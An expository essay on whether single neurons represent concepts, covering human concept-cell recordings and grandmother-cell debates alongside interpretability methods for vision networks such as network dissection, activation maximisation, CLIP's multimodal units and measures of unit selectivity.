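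### The Jennifer Aniston cells

Evidence about how brain cells respond to familiar people comes mainly from patients with epilepsy. When drugs do not control the seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes for a week or more to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the tips of the electrodes can record from single cells. Medical need determines where the electrodes go. They often reach the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for memory.

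Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight such patients. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, including some the researchers had chosen after interviewing the patient. For each picture that made at least one cell fire, the researchers showed three to eight different views of its subject in a later session. They showed every picture six times, for one second each time. A response counted only if it was more than five standard deviations above the cell's resting average and included at least two spikes.

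The wires picked up 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small clusters of cells that the software could not separate. Of these cells and clusters, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same subject. The subject was a person in 38 cases, a building in six, an animal in five and a kind of food in two.

The best-known cell, in one patient's left hippocampus, fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself but did not respond significantly to the other 80 pictures, even those that showed her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a cell fired for photographs and a drawing of the actress Halle Berry, for Berry in costume as Catwoman and for her written name, but not for other women dressed as Catwoman. Photographs and a written name have no shape or colour in common, so the cell cannot have been responding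 to a visual feature. Eight of the 132 responsive signals responded to both a person or thing and its name.

Some responses followed what the patient believed. One cluster of cells fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient thought both buildings were the opera house. Barwich describes a later experiment that used pictures of Bill Clinton's face gradually changing into George Bush's. For the ambiguous pictures, the cells' responses matched whichever man the patient reported seeing.

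Researchers now call these cells concept cells, and Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, considers whether they fit the older idea of gnostic or grandmother cells. In 2005, he and his colleagues gave three reasons to think that each cell responds to more than one concept. Eight of the 51 cells responded to two people, or to a person and an object. The sessions were too short to try more than a tiny fraction of possible pictures. And it took the researchers only about half an hour to find pictures that made the cells fire, which would be very unlikely if each cell responded to only one thing.

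The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because six of the eight signals came from clusters of cells, where one cell may have responded to one person and its neighbour to another. *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, Quian Quiroga's supplement to the 2005 paper, gives an example. The wire that recorded the Aniston cell also recorded a cell that responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and with poorer software the two would have looked like one cell that responded to both.

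### How many cells share a concept?

The third reason can be put into numbers. If cells are spread evenly over concepts and the experimenter samples both at random, then

$$\text{expected hits} = \text{cells recorded} \times \text{concepts tested} \times \frac{\text{cells per concept}}{\text{cells in the region}}$$

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, assume about a billion cells in the medial temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. An experimenter might record from 1,000 of these cells and test 100 concepts. If each concept had one cell, the expected number of matching cells would be 1,000 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000,000, so the chance of finding even one would be about one in 10,000. If each concept had 18,000 cells, as in Lettvin's story, the expected number would be 1.8. Finding a few very selective cells is therefore strong evidence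 against one cell per concept, but it fits Lettvin's story.

Researchers have found more cells that respond to concepts than Lettvin's version predicts. Waydo and colleagues assume that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things. If a billion cells were divided equally among these, with no cell serving two concepts, each concept would have between 33,000 and 100,000 cells. The 2005 study recorded 993 signals and used about 94 screening pictures per patient, so it would be expected to find between three and ten signals that responded to a concept, but it found 51. The comparison is rough, because many signals came from several cells, and because celebrities and relatives may have more than an equal share of cells. Still, the simplest explanation is that each cell responds to more than one concept.

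Waydo and colleagues estimated how many. They analysed 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients and asked what fraction of all stimuli a typical cell responds to. They began by treating every fraction from zero to one as equally likely, and then calculated how probable each was given the number of pictures that had produced a response in each session. With the five-standard-deviation threshold, their best estimate was 0.54 per cent. Two multiplications turn this into numbers of cells and concepts:

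$$0.0054 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 5.4 \text{ million cells per concept}$$

$$0.0054 \times 10{,}000 \text{ to } 30{,}000 = 54 \text{ to } 162 \text{ concepts per cell}$$

Waydo and colleagues round these to about five million cells and 50 to 150 concepts. A strict grandmother cell would respond to between 0.003 and 0.01 per cent of what a person recognises, so the estimate is far from both a grandmother-cell code and a dense one. The estimated code is also much sparser than the one in the monkey's superior temporal sulcus, a groove next to the inferior temporal cortex, where other researchers had reported that cells respond to about a third of stimuli.

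They treat 0.54 per cent as an upper bound. In the rat hippocampus, as many as 140 cells can lie within range of a bundle of four wires, yet researchers usually identify only one to five signals per electrode, so most cells stay silent and never enter the data. The pictures also showed things the patients knew well, which may produce more responses than less familiar things would. The number of concepts per cell also depends on what the cells are for. If they track only the few hundred things that currently matter to a person, each cell might respond to only one or a few.

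The calculation also assumes that all cells are equally selective, which does not fit the data well. If every cell responded to 0.54 per cent of stimuli, about 16 signals should have responded in a typical session, but on average only about eight did. In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, Magyar and Collins (2014) tested the assumption on newer recordings with about 100 pictures and found that it failed badly. A model with two groups of cells fitted the hippocampal data much better. In this model, 7 per cent of cells respond to 2.6 per cent of stimuli, and the other 93 per cent to only 0.1 per cent. The model fitted less well in other parts of the medial temporal lobe.

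On these figures, about 86 per cent of the cells that respond to exactly one of 100 pictures would come from the almost silent group, so an Aniston cell probably belongs to that group. If a person knows 10,000 to 30,000 things, a cell in that group would respond to about 10 to 30 of them. It would be closer to a grandmother cell than Waydo and colleagues' average cell, but it would still respond to more than one concept.

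### Aniston and Kudrow

Concepts that the same cell responds to are often related. One cell that fired for Jennifer Aniston also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch mention another that fired for both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, from *Star Wars*. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky.

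The first cell did not fire for the other members of the *Friends* cast, so a defender of grandmother cells cannot easily argue that it stands for a wider concept, the show itself. The defender could narrow the concept to "Aniston and Kudrow", but anyone can invent a concept to fit any set of responses after seeing them. A wider concept is a useful explanation only if it predicts responses to pictures that the patient has not yet seen.

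Page's definition allows a better defence. If the cell fires more strongly for Aniston than for anyone else, it is still her cell, even if it also responds weakly to Kudrow. Counting responses above a threshold cannot test this, because it treats strong and weak responses alike. A cell that responded equally to both actresses would not be single-purpose, but coverage could still hold, because each actress might also have her own cells among the many that nobody recorded.

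Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute the pairs to learning. They propose that a group of cells represents each person, and that when someone learns to associate two people, some cells come to belong to both groups. When researchers paired a picture that made a cell fire with one that did not, some cells began to fire for both within hours.

On this account, memory stores a link between two people in shared cells, so the code is distributed by Hinton and colleagues' definition. Magyar and Collins suggest that the cell may instead represent a memory of some event in which the person took part. But in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that responses depend on the context in which the person appears.

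### Faces that look alike

Recent studies dispute whether shared cells reflect associations at all. For *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from 3,581 cells in 19 patients. In the main experiment, 12 patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. Of the 1,577 cells that fired often enough to analyse, 155 were selective for identity, 53 of them for one celebrity and 102 for several (between two and three on average).

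Cao and colleagues then used an artificial network that recognises faces to arrange the photographs on a map, with similar-looking faces close together. For 42 of the 102 cells, the celebrities that each cell preferred all lay in one region of the map. They concluded that these cells respond to a combination of visual features, such as skin tone and the shape of the eyes, rather than to a person or an association. In other experiments, a cell's region predicted its response to new faces.

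Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, found much the same for objects. Of 121 category-selective cells, 39 responded to one category and 82 to several, and 45 of those 82 preferred categories that looked alike. A cell that preferred chairs also responded to a photograph labelled "apple", which showed a room with pictures of apples on display. The photograph lay among the chairs on the map because the chair photographs also showed rooms.

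Only 3.2 per cent of the cells in this experiment followed an axis code like the one in monkeys, less than the 5 per cent that would pass the test by chance. Recordings in *A neural computational framework for face processing in the human* suggest that cells in the human visual cortex encode faces along axes, and that cells in the medial temporal lobe respond to one region of the space those axes define. The two codes may therefore belong to successive stages of processing.

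Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that Cao, Wang and colleagues showed each photograph only once and required a response only two standard deviations above the average, so many of the selective cells could be false positives. This is a fair concern. About 79 of the 1,577 cells would meet the first of the study's two statistical criteria by chance, and the researchers reported 155 that met both. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also note that cells selective for a single person responded after 438 milliseconds on average, which is late for visual perception and more typical of memory.

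Their last objection is that people who look alike may also be linked in a patient's mind, so the map cannot show whether looks or associations explain a cell's responses. Cao, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking people to rate how strongly they associated each pair of celebrities. They classified 62 of the cells that responded to several people. Responses followed looks alone in 16 cells, associations alone in six, both in 21 and neither in 19. The 21 cells that followed both support the objection, but it does not explain the 16 that followed looks alone. If that result holds up, some cells respond to several people because those people look alike.

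Groups of cells also carry information about broad categories. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 signals from 25 patients who looked at ten pictures from each of ten categories. A computer program trained to identify the categories from the combined activity could also classify pictures that were not used in its training. So even when individual cells look highly specific, their combined activity can contain a pattern for "animal" or "food".

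### What happens without the cells?

None of these experiments included Akakhievitch's second test. Thomas and French accept that grandmother cells may exist but doubt that they do anything. They imagine a machine that uses a network to choose a customer's meal based on medical measurements. One extra output turns on a coloured light to show the choice, red for pie and green for salad. An observer could read the machine's decision from the light, but unplugging the light would not change which meal the machine chose.

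Their main evidence is that a program identifying trees from recordings of monkey brains did about as well without the category-specific cells. They suggest that these cells, even together, responded to too few trees to cover the whole category. The broadly tuned cells fired for both trees and other things but weakly preferred one or the other, and combining many of these preferences gave a reliable answer.

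However, the category-specific cells were excluded only from the analysis. They were still active in the monkey's brain during the recordings, so any influence they had on the other cells remained in the data. Silencing them in the monkey might have changed how the other cells fired, or caused the monkey to make mistakes.

Thomas and French also cite evidence from brain damage. If grandmother cells did the recognising, some patients should have lost the ability to recognise one person and nobody else. Thomas and French know of no such case, and a review of 79 case studies found none that involved the loss of just one familiar thing. They think it unlikely that the cells for one person are scattered too widely for one injury to destroy them all, because cells with similar preferences usually lie close together in the visual cortex.

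In the human hippocampus, though, neighbouring cells typically respond to unrelated things, as the Aniston and Bryant cells recorded on one wire did. An injury there would damage cells that respond to thousands of different people, but probably wouldn't destroy all the cells for any one of them. The lack of patients who have lost the ability to recognise just one person is therefore evidence against clustered grandmother cells in the visual cortex, but hardly against scattered ones in the hippocampus.

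Larger injuries are more informative. A patient known as H.M. lost much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides in an operation for epilepsy. Arruda and Quian Quiroga recount that he could no longer form new memories and lost some recent ones, but did about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge, apart from subtle deficits. The concept cells in this region are therefore probably not what Thomas and French call bottleneck cells for recognition, but they may still be essential for memory. H.M. knew that he had once had a birthday party but could not recall where it was or who came.

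### An instructive failure?

Barwich considers the grandmother cell an instructive failure. Neuroscientists never disproved the idea but mostly stopped using it, partly because they had never agreed on what it meant. The idea grew out of the theory of convergence, but Barwich thinks concept cells fit a different theory, in which small groups of cells learn associations between familiar things, even when they share no visual features.

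Roy defends grandmother cells and includes cells for abstract categories, such as cars and houses. He cites cells that respond to one object or category however it is presented, including by name. Barwich replies that a sparse code would produce such cells too, and that recognising a particular car may not involve the same process as recognising cars in general. Barwich also accuses defenders of repeatedly changing the definition to fit new results. This charge applies less to Bowers, because researchers can use his rule about familiar things to work out in advance what to test.

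Barwich's argument about where the idea came from is less damaging than it seems, because a cell could learn to respond to one person through association and still respond to nobody else. Neither Bowers's definition nor Page's depends on how a cell became selective. Statistical estimates that a typical concept cell responds to at least ten things are stronger evidence against the strict idea.

Barwich does not rule out that someone will find a grandmother cell, but confirming one directly would be hard. Magyar and Collins calculate that measuring the selectivity of a single almost silent cell would take thousands of different stimuli. Showing a patient 10,000 pictures six times each, for one second at a time, would take nearly 17 hours, even without breaks, while the sessions in 2005 lasted about 30 minutes.

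## How is a unit in a vision model matched to a concept?

In an image network, researchers can record every unit's response to millions of pictures, far more than they could show a patient. They still have to work out which concept, if any, a unit stands for.

Researchers have mostly matched a unit to a concept in one of three ways. They look at the images that activate the unit most, compute an artificial image that activates it even more, or compare where in a picture the unit is active with outlines people have drawn around objects. All three are versions of Akakhievitch's response test, since none involves removing the unit.

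### The images that activate a unit most

The simplest method is to run a large set of images through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate a unit, and look at the highest-ranked ones. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, turned this into a procedure with a score. They compared two networks of the same design, one of which had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The other had learned to sort 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into 1,000 kinds of object.

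For each unit, the researchers picked the images with the highest activations from a set of about 200,000. A photograph of a bedroom contains many things, so they then had to find which part activated the unit. They covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, recorded how much the unit's activation changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions in each image. From these changes they worked out how large an area the unit responds to, then cut out the relevant part of each image.

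Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at 60 of these cut-outs for each unit. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six kinds of concept, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. The share of pictures that fit is the unit's precision. If 50 of the 60 show a lamp, the unit has a precision of 83 per cent for lamps. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer scored above 75 per cent, the level that Zhou and colleagues required.

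The scene network was trained without object labels, yet its last convolutional layer had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. In the object network, 15 units in the same layer responded to dogs. In the scene network, the number of units for an object correlated with how common the object was in the scenes (0.54), and more strongly with how many kinds of scene it was the best clue to (0.84). Beds, for example, are a good clue to bedrooms. When the researchers deleted as much as they could from bedroom photographs without changing the network's classification, the bed remained in 87 per cent of them.

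Six units for lamps could still be a localist code, since Foldiak and Endres allow a group of units for each concept. But each of these units responded to a different type of lamp, so losing one would affect some lamps more than others, and the general concept "lamp" would be a pattern over all six. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects.

The 60 pictures are also only 0.03 per cent of the set, so a unit can have high precision for lamps and still not respond to most lamps.

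### Computing an ideal image

Instead of searching through existing pictures, researchers can compute one. This method, activation maximisation, usually starts from random noise. A program works out, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the unit's activation. It changes all the pixels a little in the right direction and repeats the calculation many times. Training works in much the same way, except that training changes the weights, while activation maximisation keeps them fixed and changes the image. The goal is the image $x$ with the highest activation $a(x)$:

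$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x) \quad \text{with } \lVert x \rVert = 1$$

The condition on the right fixes the overall strength of the image, because otherwise the program could often raise the activation without limit by scaling up every pixel. Suppose a unit receives only two pixels and computes $3x_1 + 4x_2$. Among images with a length of one, (0.6, 0.8) gives the highest activation, 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Its pixels are in the same proportion as the weights, so the ideal image shows what the unit computes. In a deep network, the relation between the ideal image and the unit's computation is far more complicated, and the search may stop at an image that is better than similar images but not the best overall.

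Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used this method and top-activating images to study units for human faces and for cats. They wanted to know whether a network could develop something like a grandmother cell from unlabelled images. They trained a network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, which took three days on 1,000 machines. The network was trained to reconstruct the frames from its own activations while keeping those activations sparse.

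Le and colleagues then tested each unit as a detector by trying 20 thresholds and keeping the best. On 37,000 pictures, 13,026 of them faces, the best unit was right 81.7 per cent of the time. In a similar test with cats, the best unit was right 74.8 per cent of the time. But in both tests, answering "no" to every picture would have been right 64.8 per cent of the time. Compared with that baseline, the face unit reduced errors by nearly half, and the famous cat unit by a little more than a quarter.

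Choosing the best of many units inflated the scores only slightly, since the best units in the same network before training reached only 67 per cent for faces and 66 per cent for cats. When the researchers removed pictures with faces from the training set, the best score for faces fell to 72.5 per cent, no better than a simple filter, so the face unit had evidently learned from the faces in the videos. It also kept responding when the researchers enlarged a face or rotated it in depth, which meets part of Lettvin's condition that a mother cell responds however the mother is presented. However, the face and cat units each respond to a category rather than to one person or one cat.

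Changing pixels separately often produces an image that activates a unit strongly but looks like noise to people. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe a remedy by Anh Nguyen and colleagues. Their method generates the image with a second network that has learned to make realistic pictures. It searches over the generator's 4,096 input numbers, favouring realism and variety as well as high activation. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Nguyen's group found a unit whose computed image looks like a lighthouse. The generator makes such images easier to recognise, but some of the detail may come from the generator rather than the unit.

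Computed images can mislead in other ways. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, mention that the method may produce a plain grey square for a unit that responds to static.

### Network dissection

Both methods end with a person looking at pictures and choosing a word. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a calculation. They combined several image collections labelled with 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. A program labelled the colours, and people had already marked the other concepts, mostly by outlining them pixel by pixel.

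For each channel, the method sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all the images. It then enlarges the channel's coarse grid of activations to the size of the picture and marks every pixel above the threshold. If $M_k$ is the area marked for unit $k$ and $L_c$ is the area that people labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

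$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The upper sum counts the pixels in both areas, and the lower sum counts those in at least one. An IoU of 1 means the areas are identical, and 0 means they never overlap.

In this small picture of 16 squares, L marks the squares that a person labelled "lamp" and U marks those where the unit is active:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
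| **A** | – | L | L | – |
| **B** | – | L, U | L, U | U |
| **C** | – | – | – | – |
| **D** | – | – | – | – |

Two squares have both marks and five have at least one, so the IoU is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. Suppose a second picture contains a lamp covering six squares, and the unit is not active anywhere in the picture. This adds nothing to the upper sum and six to the lower sum, so the IoU for both pictures together is 2 ÷ 11, or about 0.18. Unlike precision, IoU falls when the unit misses a lamp.

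Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. If a unit passes this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest score. They summarise a layer by the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. This count roughly measures how many concepts the layer covers, but it cannot show whether a unit responds to only one concept, because it ignores the unit's second-best concept.

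The researchers also asked people to judge the labels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted 71 per cent of the calculated labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent. The two kinds of label sometimes describe different features. For one unit, the calculated label was "crosswalk", while people had written "horizontal lines". Both labels can fit the same photographs, but only a unit that detects lines should respond to a window blind.

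*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, gives the kinds of concept by layer. In the first layer of that network, people could interpret 57 of 96 units, and all but two of these responded to colours or textures. In the last convolutional layer, they could interpret 194 of 256. Of these, 114 responded to objects, 23 to textures, 21 to scenes, 16 to parts, 12 to colours and eight to materials.

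The concepts matched to units depended on the task the network had been trained to do. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no units for colours, since its input contained none. When the researchers retrained an object classifier to recognise scenes, 139 of the 256 units kept their concepts. One of the others, which had responded to white dogs, came to respond to waterfalls.

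Wider layers matched more concepts, but only up to a point. Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more matches, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. A shortage of units cannot be the only reason some concepts have no matching unit. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may be unable to separate more concepts, or that separating more would not help it classify scenes.

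### Rotating the axes

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as single units. If that were true, finding a unit that responds to lamps would not show that single units have a special role.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation, which made each new axis a weighted mixture of all the units, and then dissected the new axes as if they were units. The number of different concepts matched fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. In the longer account, complete rotations also reduced the number of matches in two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

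The rotation removed no information, because a later layer can reverse it. To check that a network could learn from the rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of an AlexNet with and without the rotation. Accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without. A network can therefore classify scenes about equally well whether or not its individual axes match concepts that people can name.

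This is good evidence that training had aligned some concepts with single units. It counts against a dense code with no preferred axes, but it does not establish a localist code, because rotating a sparse distributed code usually makes it denser, which would also make matches rarer. The result also covers only random directions, and a direction chosen to match "lamp" might do so better than any single unit.

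The experiment also showed that top-activating images can mislead. When Zhou and colleagues viewed the images with the highest activations, some rotated axes looked like consistent head detectors, but their IoU over the whole set was lower than that of the best head unit.

### How much overlap is enough?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben doubts that networks represent human concepts in single units. He finds the idea of network dissection impressive but its results weak. Even the best examples overlap with their concept by only about 30 per cent. The threshold for a match is 4 per cent, which is very low and has no stated justification, yet few units pass it. In ResNet, a deeper classifier that did best on the network dissection researchers' own measure, up to 37 units match "airplane".

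On their project page, Bau and colleagues show a ResNet unit for trains with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.293, the highest of the 30 examples there. IoU is a strict measure, since two areas of equal size with that score share 45 per cent of their pixels. At the threshold of 0.04, they share less than 8 per cent, which is a poor match by everyday standards.

Scores are low partly because of the method. It counts a unit as active at only 0.5 per cent of positions, which is less than one position per image on average in the 13 by 13 grid of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. If a concept covers 5 per cent of all positions, a unit that is active only inside that area can score at most 0.005 ÷ 0.05 = 0.1. If a concept covers a fifth of all positions, as sky might, the limit is 0.025, so even a unit that is active only on sky would fail the test.

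Chance overlap is lower still. If a unit is active at a share $u$ of positions and a concept covers a share $p$, and the two have nothing to do with each other, the expected score is about

$$\frac{up}{u + p - up}$$

With $u$ at 0.005, this is at most 0.005. A unit at the threshold therefore overlaps with its concept at least eight times as much as expected by chance, and the train unit nearly 60 times as much. Such overlap is informative even when the areas match poorly.

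But a unit can overlap with airplanes more than chance predicts without being an airplane unit. A unit for runways would do so, because runways and airplanes appear close together. Random directions are a more demanding comparison, since they are computed from the same activations and tested against the same threshold. They still matched a fifth as many concepts as the units did, so an IoU just above 0.04 is weak evidence about any particular unit. Bau and colleagues note that the ranking of networks stays much the same at other thresholds, which justifies comparing networks but not labeling a single unit.

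A unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) updated the method by replacing human outlines with a computer vision program, so that each unit could be scored against 1,825 concepts. It also counted each unit as active at 1 per cent of positions. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a scene classifier, the 512 units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours.

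Unit 150 in that layer had an IoU of only 9 per cent for airplanes. The researchers then tested it on ImageNet pictures, using a single threshold on its highest activation in each picture. It separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. So a unit can indicate fairly well that a picture contains an airplane without tracing the airplane's outline. However, balanced accuracy gives airplanes and everything else equal weight, so it understates the effect of false alarms when airplanes are rare.

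Freiesleben's claim that few units pass the threshold is doubtful. He reports that about a quarter of the concepts have a match in ResNet, or about 300 concepts in a layer of some 2,000 units. Each of these concepts needs at least one unit, so at least 15 per cent of the units must pass. If, as he also says, most concepts can be linked to many units, the share must be considerably higher. The ratio that Zhou and colleagues published does not measure this share, because it divides the number of different concepts by the number of units, so 37 airplane units count as only one concept.

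The 37 airplane units conflict with the idea of exactly one unit per concept, but not with Lettvin's version, in which he imagined 18,000 cells for mother. If they resemble the lamp units, each may respond to a particular kind or view of an airplane. That would also help to explain the low scores. If one type of airplane made up a tenth of all airplane pixels, a unit that perfectly outlined only that type would have an IoU of 0.1 for "airplane". The label "airplane" would be too broad for that unit, and the general concept would again be spread over several units.

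Freiesleben's most basic objection is that overlap cannot show what a unit contributes to the network's answer. He considers this contribution essential to representing a concept.

### Photographs, drawings and names

Concept cells in the human brain respond to a person's written name as well as to photographs of that person. Goh, Olah and colleagues found units with the same property in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). They used top-activating images and activation maximisation, and showed the model pictures of written words. One unit responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, photographs of spiders and the written word "spider".

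The researchers examined a unit for Donald Trump by hand-labelling about 650 images from across a wide range of its activations, not only the highest. Over 90 per cent of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues avoid the term "grandmother neuron" for such units because of these associations. By Page's definition, the Trump unit could still be Trump's, just as the cell that fired for both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow could be Aniston's. CLIP also has a unit for *Friends* that responds to Aniston.

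CLIP's code for people is localist for a few celebrities at most. Trump was the only person with a unit in every version of CLIP that the researchers studied. Most of the people whom CLIP recognises have no unit of their own, and the model represents them by combining units, often for related concepts. For example, the Trump unit helps to represent Pence. Several units responded weakly to Hillary Clinton, but all of them responded more strongly to something else.

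In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76 per cent to be interpretable and 18 per cent to be polysemantic, meaning that the units responded to several seemingly unrelated things. They could not interpret the other 6 per cent. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent.

CLIP can misclassify images because it responds to both words and pictures. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, describes a finance unit that responds to piggy banks and dollar signs, and reports that written dollar signs can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. This suggests that the finance unit affects the classification but doesn't prove it, because the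 dollar signs also change the activations of other units.

The researchers also looked for a San Francisco unit but found none, although CLIP could often recognise that their own photographs came from the city, and sometimes from which neighbourhood. The concept did not break down neatly into units for "California" and "city" either. OpenAI suggests that the information may lie along a direction or in some more complicated pattern. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a framework for checking the labels given to units, defines a unit as anything that produces one number for each input, including a single neuron, a channel, a direction or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers can therefore label a direction for San Francisco and test that label in the same way as the label on a Spider-Man unit.

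## How selective are vision units when every image is counted?

A unit's strongest images are a small and unusual sample of everything it responds to. Suppose a researcher runs 50,000 photographs through a network, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and the 20 that activate a certain unit most all show school buses. "School bus unit" seems a fair name. The researcher then lowers the threshold until 40 of the 50 buses pass. About 1 per cent of the other 49,950 photographs pass too, which is roughly 500 pictures. So only about 7 per cent of the photographs that activate the unit show a school bus:

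$$\frac{40}{40 + 500} \approx 0.07$$

The unit is 80 times as likely to respond to a school bus as to another picture, but there are 999 times as many other pictures. For buses to make up half of the active images, only 40 of the other pictures, or 0.08 per cent, could activate the unit. A higher threshold would remove false alarms but miss more buses. A threshold just below the 20 highest activations gives no false alarms but misses 30 of the 50 buses.

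### Measures of selectivity

Precision, in the sense that Zhou and colleagues gave it, is the share of a unit's strongest images that fit one concept. Class-conditional mean activation selectivity, which Ari Morcos and colleagues used in 2018, compares the average activation for a class, $\mu_A$, with the average for all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

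A unit's hit rate is the share of images in a class that activate it above a threshold, and its false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Strict localist selectivity requires every image in the class to activate the unit more than any image outside the class.

If the school bus unit has an average activation of 40 for buses and 2 for everything else, it scores as follows:

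| Measure | Score | What the measure ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision among the top 20** | 100% | All weaker responses, including those to 30 buses |
| **Class-conditional mean selectivity** | 0.90 | How much activations vary within each group |
| **Informedness** | 0.79 | How rare buses are |
| **Strict localist selectivity** | Fails | How close the unit came to passing |

Mean selectivity can overstate or understate how well a unit picks out a category, as Gale and colleagues showed in 2020 with invented data. A unit that responds to only one image, of a bus, gets a perfect score of 1 for buses even though it misses every other bus. A unit that is highly active for every image, but always slightly more active for buses, scores only 0.06, even though a threshold could separate the buses perfectly.

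*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* describes two checks on such measures. The first deletes half of the correct labels at random, which should lower the score because the labels no longer match what the unit responds to. If 25 of the 50 school buses lose their labels, the hit rate stays at about 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate rises only from 1.00 to 1.04 per cent, so informedness hardly changes. But among the images that activate the unit, the share labelled as school buses falls by half, from 7.4 to 3.7 per cent.

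The second check adds labels to test whether a measure gives a lower score to a concept that is too broad. Precision among the strongest images does not lower the score, since "vehicle" would also get 100 per cent for the bus unit. Only five of the 18 measures passed both checks. They include intersection over union (IoU) and the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of active images that belong to the class, but not the plain difference between average activations.

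### Monarch butterflies in AlexNet

In the same 2020 study, Gale and colleagues applied several measures to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through it, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and examined 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

None of these units was strictly localist. But in the last hidden layer, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined there had a mean selectivity above 0.9. Units that were selective by one measure were often not selective by another. Precision had a correlation of 0.38 with mean selectivity and only 0.15 with informedness. One unit had a mean selectivity of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly.

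One of the most selective units was for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, so it easily passed Zhou and colleagues' test for an object detector. But those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Another Monarch unit came closest to being localist, but only 8 per cent of the Monarchs activated it more than any non-Monarch photograph did.

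A third Monarch unit had the highest informedness, 0.91. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of the images above its best threshold were not Monarchs. That figure is slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9 per cent of the other photographs, or about 65,000, passed the threshold, so at most 98 per cent of the images above it were not Monarchs. Even so, a unit with 50 false alarms for every Monarch is a poor Monarch detector on its own.

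The same result can look much better as balanced accuracy. An informedness of 0.91 equals a balanced accuracy of 95.5 per cent, well above the 85.6 per cent for Bau and colleagues' airplane unit, even though only one picture in 580 is a Monarch.

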